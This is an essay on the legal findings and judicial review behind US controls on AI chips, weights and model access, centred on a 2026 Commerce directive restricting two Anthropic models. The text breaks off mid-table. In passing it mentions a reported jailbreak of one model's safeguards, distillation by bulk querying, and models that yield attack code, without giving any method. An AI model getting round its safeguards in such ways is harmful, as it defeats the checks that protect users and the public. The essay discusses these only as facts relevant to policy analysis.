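# How far AI regulators can rely on stated rationales for controls on compute and model access

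## What an official finding is, and what it must connect

In the United States, an official who wants to restrict the sale of AI chips, the transfer of AI models or online access to them usually has to state a reason first. The statute that grants the power usually specifies the kind of reason required, such as a threat to national security. Lawyers call this statement a finding. Companies have to plan around findings, judges sometimes have to decide whether to accept them, and drafters have to write them, often about technology that is only weeks old.

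On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the AI company Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He cited laws meant to keep civilian technology away from the intelligence services of hostile militaries. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which drew on a copy of the letter, he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after a review. What would a full written reason have had to show?

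### The statement, the evidence and the power

A finding is an official statement of fact or judgment on which a legal power or a control rests. The evidence is whatever persuaded the official to make it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence, about one narrow method of getting round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The finding is the judgment that someone in government drew from that evidence, presumably that foreign access to the model endangered national security. An official can base a finding on a sound test result and still claim far more than the test showed, and a finding based on almost no evidence can still be correct.

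The administrative record is the set of documents an agency had before it when it decided. A court normally judges the decision on those documents, so a persuasive briefing that nobody wrote down may do little to support the decision in court.

A finding does not, by itself, require anyone to do anything. In 1993 Congress passed a resolution apologising for the overthrow of the Hawaiian kingdom. Its "whereas" clauses described Native Hawaiians' claims to their land, and Hawaii's supreme court relied on them to stop the state from selling a parcel on Maui. In 2009 the US Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because such clauses have no operative effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*.

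A finding can allow officials to use a power that Congress has set out in statute. Under the U.S. Code, officials from several agencies make a finding when they identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The Commerce Secretary then uses the power to control their export, if necessary with a letter informing a single company that it needs a licence. Even a correct finding may not be enough, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind most controls on civilian technology, also lets officials use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" on a list of ten.

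Whether an official finding has to be correct depends on the statute's wording. *The President's Subjective and Objective Legal Obligations* (Roisman, 2023) shows this for presidents, distinguishing statutes that grant a power when a condition exists from those that grant it when the president "finds" or "determines" that the condition exists. Suppose a law allows sanctions on a country for using chemical weapons against its own people, and a president concludes, honestly and after proper thought but wrongly, that a country did so. The sanctions are lawful if the statute requires only the president's determination, but not if it requires that the weapons were actually used. Even when a determination is enough, Roisman's account requires the president to have a proper motive, hold an honest belief and deliberate to some extent. *The Reviewability of the President's Statutory Powers* (Stack,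 2009) goes further, arguing that it is impossible to tell whether a president validly used such a power without reviewing the determination. Agencies ordinarily work under a separate and much more detailed body of administrative law, but much of it does not apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these export controls. ECRA exempts what officials do under it from the rulemaking and judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency action.

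### Who makes findings

Presidents constantly make official findings. Besides the chemical-weapons case, Roisman's earlier *Presidential Factfinding* (2019) gives the example of a president who must find a cause, such as neglect of duty, before firing an officer whom the law protects from removal.

The Constitution does not generally require Congress to make findings. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft House bills, calls them "generally unnecessary" in its *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026). It makes an exception for findings that help to establish Congress's power over an activity, for example by showing how the activity affects interstate commerce. Findings in the text of a bill tend to carry more weight than findings in a committee report, because both houses passed the bill's text.

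Findings can also backfire. In the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, Congress included a finding on how many Americans had disabilities. In 2002 the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress would have given a much higher number if it had meant "disability" broadly, so the Court read the law narrowly. Congress had to amend it in 2008. A drafter who puts a figure into an AI bill, such as the number of models that pose a danger, runs the same risk.

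Agencies make findings when they write rules. In January 2025, for example, BIS issued a rule on the spread of advanced AI. The rule, since rescinded, rested on a judgment about which models were powerful enough to matter.

State legislatures also make findings, and some are hardly factual. Missouri once opened an abortion statute by stating that human life begins at conception. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated that preamble as a value judgment that did not itself regulate anything. Evidence could not have confirmed or refuted it in the way that evidence can test a claim about what a chip or a model does.

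### Chips, weights and access

AI controls reach three quite different things, and a finding that fits one of them may not fit the others.

Officials can count chips. BIS rates each by total processing performance, which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, so a chip that does 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 1,600. They can add up compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run models, in the same way. Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) describes a 2023 presidential order, since revoked, that told the Commerce Department to make owners of large computing clusters report where the clusters were and how much total computing power each had. These counts can miss foreign use, because a foreign company can rent chips in somebody else's data centre without receiving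 any, which lawyers call remote access. For that reason, the same order would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models of a kind useful for cyberattacks.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model or copy it again. No government can recall the weights once they are released, so a control on them has almost all of its effect before the first release. The January 2025 rule reflected this. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that BIS set its threshold at 10^26 training operations but did not control any model whose developer had already published the weights.

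A user with API access gets neither chips nor weights. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the user sends a prompt over the internet, receives an answer, and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the model's abilities reach people all over the world while the weights stay in the United States. Unlike a leaked file, API access can be cut off at once and restored to selected users. Anthropic cut it off within hours of Lutnick's letter, and on 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners back in.

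Cutting off access does not take back what users already have. Someone who prompted the model for working attack code keeps the code, and someone who sent huge numbers of questions to train a rival model on the replies, a practice called distillation, keeps the replies. Still, a finding about access has to address what somebody could extract through prompts with the provider's safeguards and monitoring running, whereas a finding about weights has to cover everyone who might ever hold a copy, all of whom could remove any safeguards.

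### The four steps of the evidentiary link

The evidentiary link is the chain of evidence from the regulated activity to the feared harm, and from the control to less of that harm. For a security control it has four steps:

1. The activity gives somebody a capability.
2. A named kind of actor would get that capability.
3. That actor would use it to cause the harm.
4. The control would reduce the harm.

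Doubt compounds along the chain, so the conclusion is much less certain than any single step makes it look. An official who is 80 per cent sure of each of four steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure of the whole chain. That may still justify a control if the harm is bad enough.

Findings outside AI have failed at each of these points. The Congressional Research Service guide covers the four Supreme Court cases below, though the justices applied several different constitutional tests and did not group the cases this way.

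**The activity gives a capability.** Congress had banned, among other things, images that people merely promoted as child pornography. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court noted that the findings dealt at length with material that looks like child pornography but were "silent" on images that people only advertised that way. Congress had gathered evidence about a related activity. AI regulators could easily make the same mistake. Proof that someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards is weak evidence that a customer who can only type prompts can do so.

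**A finding must show that a named actor would get the compute or model access.** In *Board of Trustees v. Garrett* (2001), state employees in Alabama sought damages from their employer under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Congress had found discrimination in employment but had not mentioned the states, and the Court read the omission as Congress's judgment that nobody had documented a pattern of unconstitutional conduct by states. Lutnick's letter had a related mismatch. It relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it covered every foreign person. Legion, a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, was one of the companies that sued over it.

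Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official gave a different explanation, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" over vulnerabilities. If that was fair, it is relevant to this step, because a careless provider makes it more likely that the wrong people get through. It does not show who those people are or what they would do.

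**The actor would cause the harm.** In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court considered numerous congressional findings on what gender-motivated violence does to victims and their families. Nobody on the Court disputed that the violence was real. But Congress was relying on its power over interstate commerce, and the majority thought the causal chain from the violence to interstate commerce was too long, since the same reasoning would erase the line between national and local authority. Detailed findings about the violence could not make up for its weak link to commerce. In the Anthropic case, the Harvard Law Review essay observes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. That omission matters because a foreign intelligence service might use a chatbot mainly to translate newspapers.

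**The control would reduce the harm.** The Voting Rights Act required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules, and it used a formula to determine which ones. Congress renewed the formula in 2006. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck it down because it rested on "40-year-old facts having no logical relation to the present day". Congress had compiled a newer record but had not used it to decide which places the formula should cover.

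This last step is the easiest for officials to skip, because a control on something dangerous feels useful. ECRA does not let them skip it entirely. When agencies identify a technology for control, the law requires them to consider how it is developing abroad, how controls may affect its development at home, and how well controls would limit its spread. The 2025 rule on weights used a similar idea. BIS exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best model with published weights, where a control would have denied an adversary very little. Anthropic made the same argument about Fable. It said it had checked the reported technique and found the same level of ability in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in saying so, but other people could test the claim.

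When a government restricts speech, the Supreme Court combines most of the chain into one requirement. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a plurality wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation will in fact alleviate them. Courts require less justification for most other controls.

### Predictions and present facts

Findings about national security are mostly predictions, such as what a foreign intelligence service would do with a model or whether a licence requirement would slow it down. They concern people who are trying to hide their plans. The January 2025 rule was an extreme case, because BIS acknowledged that it did not believe any existing model met its threshold. It was regulating models that it expected to arrive soon.

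Findings about commerce are mostly claims about economic effects, many of which can be measured. Congress may regulate economic activity within a single state if it substantially affects interstate commerce. In 1981 the Supreme Court deferred to Congress's findings about how surface coal mining affects interstate commerce. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel* (1964), Congress had made no formal findings, and the Court relied on testimony Congress had heard about hotels that impeded interstate travel by turning away Black travellers. The equivalent evidence for AI would be interstate sales of chips and subscriptions, or the electricity that data centres buy.

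The two kinds of finding overlap. Congress may predict that a market will suffer if it does nothing, and a security finding usually rests on some hard fact, such as a demonstrated jailbreak. But they tend to go wrong differently. A commerce finding can be accurate and still fail, as in *Morrison*, because the effect is too remote to give Congress the power to regulate the activity. A security finding is hard to prove wrong. If nobody had misused Fable during the eighteen days of controls, an official could have credited the controls, and a critic could have answered that nobody would have misused it anyway.

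A reviewer can still check the parts of the prediction that are already true or false. In June 2026, someone with access to other models could have largely established in an afternoon of testing whether they could find the same software flaws. Testing could not have shown what Chinese or Russian military intelligence would have done with Fable. The parts that can be checked also go out of date, probably much faster in AI than in voting. The U.S. Code calls for a "regular, ongoing" process to identify the technologies that matter, and a comparison between one company's model and its rivals' may need redoing within months.

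## Which reviewer examines the finding, and how closely

How closely a court examines a finding depends mostly on the statute behind the control and on whose rights the control affects. If the Commerce Department restricts an AI model under ECRA because it concludes that hostile armed forces could benefit from it, a judge will hardly ever ask whether that conclusion is true. Under many other statutes, a judge reviewing the same conclusion on the same evidence would at least want a reasoned explanation. If the control stops Americans from publishing something, the government may have to show that the harm is real.

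### Export controls

ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) means that BIS does not have to invite public comment before it makes a rule, and that opponents of the rule cannot use the APA to challenge it in court. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section, has two exceptions, both concerning penalties. It also leaves in force the part of the APA that requires agencies to publish their rules.

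The one remaining duty to give reasons requires the President to tell two congressional committees in advance about any proposed change to the export regulations and explain its "intent and rationale". A letter to one company, such as Lutnick's to Anthropic, does not change the regulations, so the duty probably does not apply to it.

Congress withdrew the APA's route to court, but a company can still sue by claiming that a control violates the Constitution. FedEx did so after BIS accused it of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to blacklisted customers in France and Pakistan. It argued that the government could not constitutionally punish a carrier for unknowingly helping with an illegal export. A district judge rejected the claim after asking only whether the policy had a rational basis, the easiest constitutional test for a government to pass.

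A company can also claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its powers. The leading case under ECRA is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Changji operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the United States has determined that China imprisons Uyghurs and subjects them to forced labour. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List, which cuts listed firms off from most American exports. The department's stated reason was that Changji used forced labour. Changji denied this, petitioned for removal and sued.

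To win, Changji had to show that Congress had not expressly barred this kind of lawsuit, that it had no other way to bring the claim, and that the department had plainly exceeded its powers by violating a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. The dispute was over the last requirement. ECRA tells the Commerce Secretary to list foreign parties that threaten security in certain ways, such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and human rights abuses are not among them. The court answered that another clause lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the statute, and that the statute elsewhere names human rights as an aim of export policy. Changji would have lost even if its reading had been the better one, because nothing in ECRA clearly forbade the listing.

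Changji also argued that the department had offered none of the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulations require for a listing. The court doubted that an agency could ever exceed its powers by breaking a regulation rather than a statute. In any case, it said, it had no occasion to "flyspeck" an order's findings or explanation, because that would largely restore the review that Congress had removed. Changji stayed on the list, and the court did not examine whether its mill used forced labour.

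Eleven days earlier the same court, the D.C. Circuit, had decided *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx argued that Congress had withdrawn only APA review from export cases, so judges should still ask, under their usual standard, whether the agency had exceeded its authority. The court disagreed. It held that ordinary errors of law or fact are not enough for such a claim to succeed, and that judges owe the government further deference when a statute concerns national security. It called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Supreme Court repeated the phrase in 2025 in *NRC v. Texas*, a dispute over a nuclear waste site, and confirmed that a challenger must point to a specific prohibition in a statute.

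All this would have made Lutnick's letter very hard to attack on the evidence. Its most obvious weakness was that it covered far more people than the regulation it cited, but the *Changji* judges doubted they could correct that sort of mismatch with a regulation.

The missing explanation is a slightly more promising ground for a challenge. In the FedEx opinion, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that an earlier ultra vires decision had applied the rule that a court may uphold an agency's action only for reasons the agency gave at the time. If that rule applies, government lawyers could not defend an unexplained letter with reasons first offered in court. However, the agency in the earlier case had never offered any interpretation of its statute, and the rule is hard to reconcile with the refusal in *Changji* to examine explanations. Relying on it would be risky for a company.

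In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, concludes that courts will probably still uphold BIS's broad use of the term "national security". *Loper Bright* is about what statutes mean. Whether a particular mill uses forced labour, or a particular model can write attack code, is a question of fact, and ECRA keeps most such questions away from judges.

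### Review under the ordinary rules

Most agencies, including many that deal with security, get no such protection. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) describes hundreds of APA cases, on subjects from tariffs to security clearances, and finds that courts have become less willing to defer to the government in this area. In 2014, for example, a judge in Oregon held that the government's procedure for challenging placement on the No Fly List violated the APA, and officials changed it. The APA exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from public comment, but an agency that uses this exception still needs a good reason for its decision.

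The usual test is arbitrary-and-capricious review, as set out in the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision. The Reagan administration had dropped a rule requiring carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, arguing that the rule might not save many lives because carmakers planned to use belts that people could easily detach. The Court found this reason inadequate because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

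The Court listed four ways an agency can fail review. It can rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. It can entirely overlook an important aspect of the problem, as the highway agency did with airbags. It can give an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it. Or its explanation can be so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

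Anthropic would have had several arguments under this test. Whether rival models already had the same ability as Fable looks like an important aspect of the problem, and Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. If the aim was to punish the company, the senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" may also have introduced a factor that Congress did not intend the agency to consider. But winning might not have helped much, because an agency that loses in this way can usually write a better explanation and reach the same result.

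Courts use a separate test, substantial evidence, for many disputes about facts. Congress wrote a version of it into the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, under which the Secretary of State designates foreign terrorist organisations. As Donohue notes, a court must set aside a designation that lacks "substantial support" in the administrative record or in classified information that the government gives the court, so a group can lose on evidence it has never seen. Still, Congress told judges here, as it did not in ECRA, to check the factual basis of a security finding, in a field at least as sensitive as chips.

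Other security powers also come with some review. Companies have gone to court over the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies, and Anthropic has challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk in court. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency, and President Trump used it against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in August 2020. The Commerce Department then published a list of banned transactions, but federal courts blocked the bans before they took effect because the bans went beyond what IEEPA allows. The same department had listed Changji's mill under ECRA in July 2020.

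Review also depends on who makes the decision. Since *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), nobody has been able to challenge a president's own decision as arbitrary under the APA, because a president is not an "agency" under that statute. Courts can still review whether the decision is constitutional. According to Donohue, lower courts apply *Franklin* only where the president has final legal responsibility for the last step that affects people. If a president makes a finding and leaves a department to decide how to act on it, a court may be able to review the department's decision.

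### Controls on speech

Courts can still review First Amendment challenges, because ECRA's exemption does not cover constitutional claims. When a law targets speech for its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

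This problem arose in the 1990s with export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for the source code, a set of English instructions and the academic paper describing the method, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

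Their reasoning is awkward for BIS because the lack of judicial review, which protects it in a case like Changji's, was one of the defects that invalidated the encryption rules. A licensing scheme for speech needs a short, fixed deadline and prompt access to a court, and the censor must be the one to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules set a 90-day deadline but lifted it whenever officials referred an application to the President, and they allowed no judicial review of the final decision.

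In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so its arguments are useful but not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people cannot read but musicians can. The court said that under intermediate scrutiny the government had to show that the harms were real and that the rule would actually relieve them. It found that the record did not resolve whether national security should outweigh the free exchange of code. It sent the case back for reconsideration under newly relaxed regulations, without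 deciding whether the government's security finding was adequate.

The Supreme Court took a more trusting view in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law bans "material support" for listed foreign terrorist organisations, including training and expert advice. Activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to use international law and to petition the United Nations. Six justices upheld the ban as applied to the activists.

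In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the majority applied a test more demanding than intermediate scrutiny, because whether the ban applied depended on what the activists said. But it gave weight to Congress's finding that any contribution to a foreign terrorist organization helps its criminal conduct, and to a State Department official's statement agreeing with it. The government did not have to prove every step in its reasoning before the Court would respect its conclusions. Justice Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the government had failed to show how stopping these particular activities would help to fight terrorism. The six justices in the majority relied on Congress's judgment for that last step. A court can therefore apply a demanding test without examining the evidence closely.

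### What the Court accepted about TikTok

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would make it illegal to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The app had 170 million American users. TikTok and some of those users sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They chose intermediate scrutiny because one of the government's reasons, stopping China from collecting Americans' data, was unrelated to what people said on the app.

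The government needed a chain of evidence much like the one behind an AI control. The first step was to show what data TikTok collected. A House committee report and a draft agreement between the company and the government described this data, which included phone contacts, location and typing patterns. The second was to show that China could obtain it. Chinese law obliges companies such as ByteDance to help with intelligence work and gives the state access to their data. TikTok did not seriously dispute either point. It disputed the third step, that China would demand the data, arguing that this was unlikely because China had better ways to spy.

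The Supreme Court noted that China had spent years building datasets on Americans. It found that TikTok had given no reason to doubt that the government's prediction, that China would use the app to collect Americans' data, was at least a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The government could therefore win even if China had never used TikTok this way. The justices also accepted that a sale would address the problem directly. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as disclosure requirements, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the least restrictive option.

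The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The Court did not rule on whether that was a proper justification, because it found that Congress would have passed the law out of concern for the data alone. It also relied only on the public record and set aside classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not been allowed to see. Justice Gorsuch approved of both decisions. On the first, he wrote that what one man calls "covert content manipulation" another calls "editorial discretion".

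A government lawyer defending an AI control would cite this case, but it would help less than it seems to. The justices had only a week between the hearing and their decision, and they stressed that the ruling was narrow. They also had a long public record, because officials had been raising the same concern since 2020 and had spent much of 2021 and 2022 negotiating with ByteDance. By contrast, Anthropic had received a letter and, by its own account, some verbal evidence.

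### Are weights or answers speech?

The encryption cases are the nearest precedents for model weights, and both sides can use them. Researchers publish weights so that other people can study, test and build on them, which is roughly what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. That weights do something when a computer runs them would not by itself decide whether they are protected. The Ninth Circuit panel rejected the idea that even "one drop" of direct functionality removes the protection expression would otherwise have, and the Sixth Circuit thought function affected how far the government may regulate code, not whether the Constitution protects it.

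On the other side, both courts relied heavily on the fact that programmers read source code. Nobody writes weights by hand or can read billions of numbers as one reads a program. Specialists can work out some of what the numbers do, but mainly by experimenting on the model rather than by reading them. The dissenting judge in *Bernstein* argued that most people who want encryption code want to use it, not discuss it. That is surely truer of weights. The majority also made clear that it was not holding all software to be expressive.

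The claim for weights therefore seems weaker, although a court might treat a university group that publishes a small model with a paper more favorably than a company that sells copies of a large one.

Answers delivered through an API are easier to see as speech, because they are mostly words. Americans have a right to receive information as well as to speak, and the Supreme Court has held that a platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to show. A developer could claim that training a model to answer in a certain way is also expression. The government would reply that no person composes the answers, and that a licence requirement for foreign users leaves the company free to serve Americans. It could add that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, as the justices noted in the TikTok case.

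The *Bernstein* panel addressed a version of that last argument. The judges wrote that what mattered was Bernstein's right to speak, not the right of foreigners to hear him. The facts of June 2026 would also help a challenger, because the control on foreigners ended up making the model unavailable to Americans too.

The level of scrutiny would depend largely on the reason officials had written down. If they found that a model gives foreign users working attack code, their concern would be the content of its answers, and a court might treat the control as content-based, as the Supreme Court did with the ban on advising the PKK. If they found that rivals were copying the model by collecting its answers in bulk, the content would hardly matter and intermediate scrutiny would be more likely. A precise finding about what the model can tell people is therefore both the best evidence of a dangerous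 capability and the kind of finding most likely to bring strict scrutiny.

Licensing carries a further risk for the government. If a court accepted that answers are speech, it could follow the reasoning in *Bernstein* and strike down a licensing scheme for lacking deadlines and judicial review, without weighing the evidence of danger.

### State "right to compute" laws

Under Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test is very close to strict scrutiny, and it applies whether or not speech is involved. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar measures.

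The Act binds Montana's state and local governments. A Montana agency that wanted to cap the size of training runs in the state could not rely only on a federal finding that large runs are dangerous, because that finding may have faced no stricter review than the one in *Changji*. But the Act does not bind BIS, because federal law overrides state law. A later Montana legislature can also amend or repeal it.

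### The Government Accountability Office

Congress has its own reviewer, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. In 2026 it reviewed how the Commerce Department had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule on chips and model weights. On 13 May 2025 the department had announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule and that its staff would not enforce it in the meantime. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required the department to send it to Congress before it took effect.

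The GAO replied on 12 May 2026, almost a year after the press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, so it could not review it. But it found that the instruction not to enforce was a rule, which the department had never submitted, because it suspended licensing and reporting requirements for every company at once. The GAO took the department's claim that its action would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace" as confirmation that the instruction was more than internal housekeeping.

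The GAO did not examine whether the Diffusion Rule had rested on a sound finding or whether the department had good reasons for dropping it. It also could not order BIS to enforce the rule. After its decision, Congress could have passed a resolution cancelling the non-enforcement policy, but the resolution would have needed either the signature of the President, whose own Commerce Department had adopted the policy, or enough votes to override his veto. BIS continued not to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

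The table sets out the main routes, roughly from the least searching question about the evidence to the most searching.

| Control | Statute | Reviewer | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of a published export rule | Congressional Review Act | GAO, then Congress | Is this a rule that Congress should have received? |
| Entity List entry or licence letter | ECRA | Federal court | Did the agency plainly break a clear command in the statute? |
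| Agency action with ordinary review | APA | Federal court | Did the agency explain its choice in a way that fits the evidence? |
| Terrorist designation | Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act | Federal court | Does the record, including secret evidence, give substantial support? |
| Forced sale of a foreign-owned app | 2024 law on TikTok | Supreme Court | Is the feared harm a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and does the law burden too much speech? |
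| State limit on computing in Montana | Right to Compute Act | Montana courts | Is the limit demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored? |

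## Whether the statute covers the activity at all

A finding lets officials use a power that Congress has granted, but it cannot expand that power. If no statute allowed the Commerce Department to restrict what foreigners type into a chatbot, proof that the chatbot helps hostile hackers would be a good argument for a new law, but it would not make the restriction lawful.

### Who decides what a statute means

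*Loper Bright* (2024), which ended *Chevron* deference, began when a federal fisheries agency decided that herring boat owners should pay for the observers it could put on their boats to check for overfishing, at up to about $710 a day. The statute did not clearly allow or forbid this, and the lower courts accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. The Supreme Court held that judges must find the best reading themselves, and sent the case back without deciding who had to pay. The agency's evidence about overfishing did not matter, because it could not show whether Congress had let the agency charge the owners.

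The Court noted in the same opinion that judges still defer to an agency's fact-finding. They may also give some weight to an agency's reading of its statute, particularly if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. Congress can also leave a decision to an agency, in which case a judge checks only that the agency stayed within the grant. ECRA contains several broad grants of that kind, which helps BIS. But BIS advised industry for about seventeen years that renting out computing power was not an export, so a different reading adopted in 2026 should get little extra weight.

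*Loper Bright* may help companies challenging export controls less than it helps other litigants. The Court was interpreting the APA's instruction that judges decide "all relevant questions of law", which does not apply to controls under ECRA, so a company would still have to meet the *Changji* standard. The company could quote *Loper Bright* for the older idea that judges decide what the law means. But a judge who thinks BIS's reading of ECRA is only the second best will usually have to leave the control in place.

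### Tariffs and the emergency that nobody ruled on

The clearest recent example of a control that failed in court despite the finding behind it is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 2026. IEEPA, the emergency statute behind the 2020 action against TikTok, lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. Learning Resources, an Illinois maker of educational toys, was among the businesses that sued.

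The Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the statute lists many things a president may do to a transaction, such as investigating, blocking or prohibiting it, but never mentions duties. He also reasoned that when Congress hands over part of its taxing power, it does so expressly and with limits. Roberts and two other justices added that no president had used IEEPA this way in nearly fifty years. Under the major questions doctrine, they said, judges should expect clear words before finding a power of such economic importance in an old statute. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports and that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs.

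The justices did not decide whether drug trafficking or the trade deficit was really an emergency, because the statute would not have authorized tariffs even if they were. In May 2025 a lower court, the Court of International Trade, had held that the drug-related tariffs also failed because they did not "deal with" trafficking and only put pressure on foreign governments. Whether a measure deals with the stated threat is the last step of the evidentiary link, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it.

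On the day of the ruling, Trump turned to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which does authorise a surcharge on imports. That section requires a different finding, about the balance of payments, and limits the surcharge to 15 per cent and its duration to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

The ruling does little to stop a president from using IEEPA to ban exports of AI chips, because the statute expressly covers exports and lets him prohibit transactions. It is more useful to companies that object to a power because no official has used it before. In 2026, the Commerce Department twice took actions open to that objection.

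### The June directive

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive to Anthropic an unprecedented use of export control laws because it extended them from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model. Anthropic received the directive on Friday 12 June and, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed an individual licence for every export, re-export or in-country transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg News, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement included "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

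Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had by then evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach someone other than the intended user. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He cited "significant progress" in talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also reserved the right to adjust the requirements again.

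The letter exempted the partners listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It contained no such exemption for Fable 5, the less powerful model. For four days, therefore, approved organisations could use the stronger model while every foreigner still needed a licence for the weaker one. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

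Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited on 12 June, and the government needed only one of them to be valid. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on emerging technologies. The second was section 744.22(b) of BIS's Export Administration Regulations, on foreign military intelligence.

### The power over emerging technologies

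Section 4817 sets out how several departments identify technologies for control. Unlike most of ECRA, it requires a public comment period. The table compares the section with what happened in June.

| What section 4817 provides | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The President leads a process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify the technology | The government published no identification of either model |
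| Officials use public and classified information, reviews of foreign investment, and advice from technical committees | By Anthropic's account, officials gave it verbal evidence of one jailbreak |
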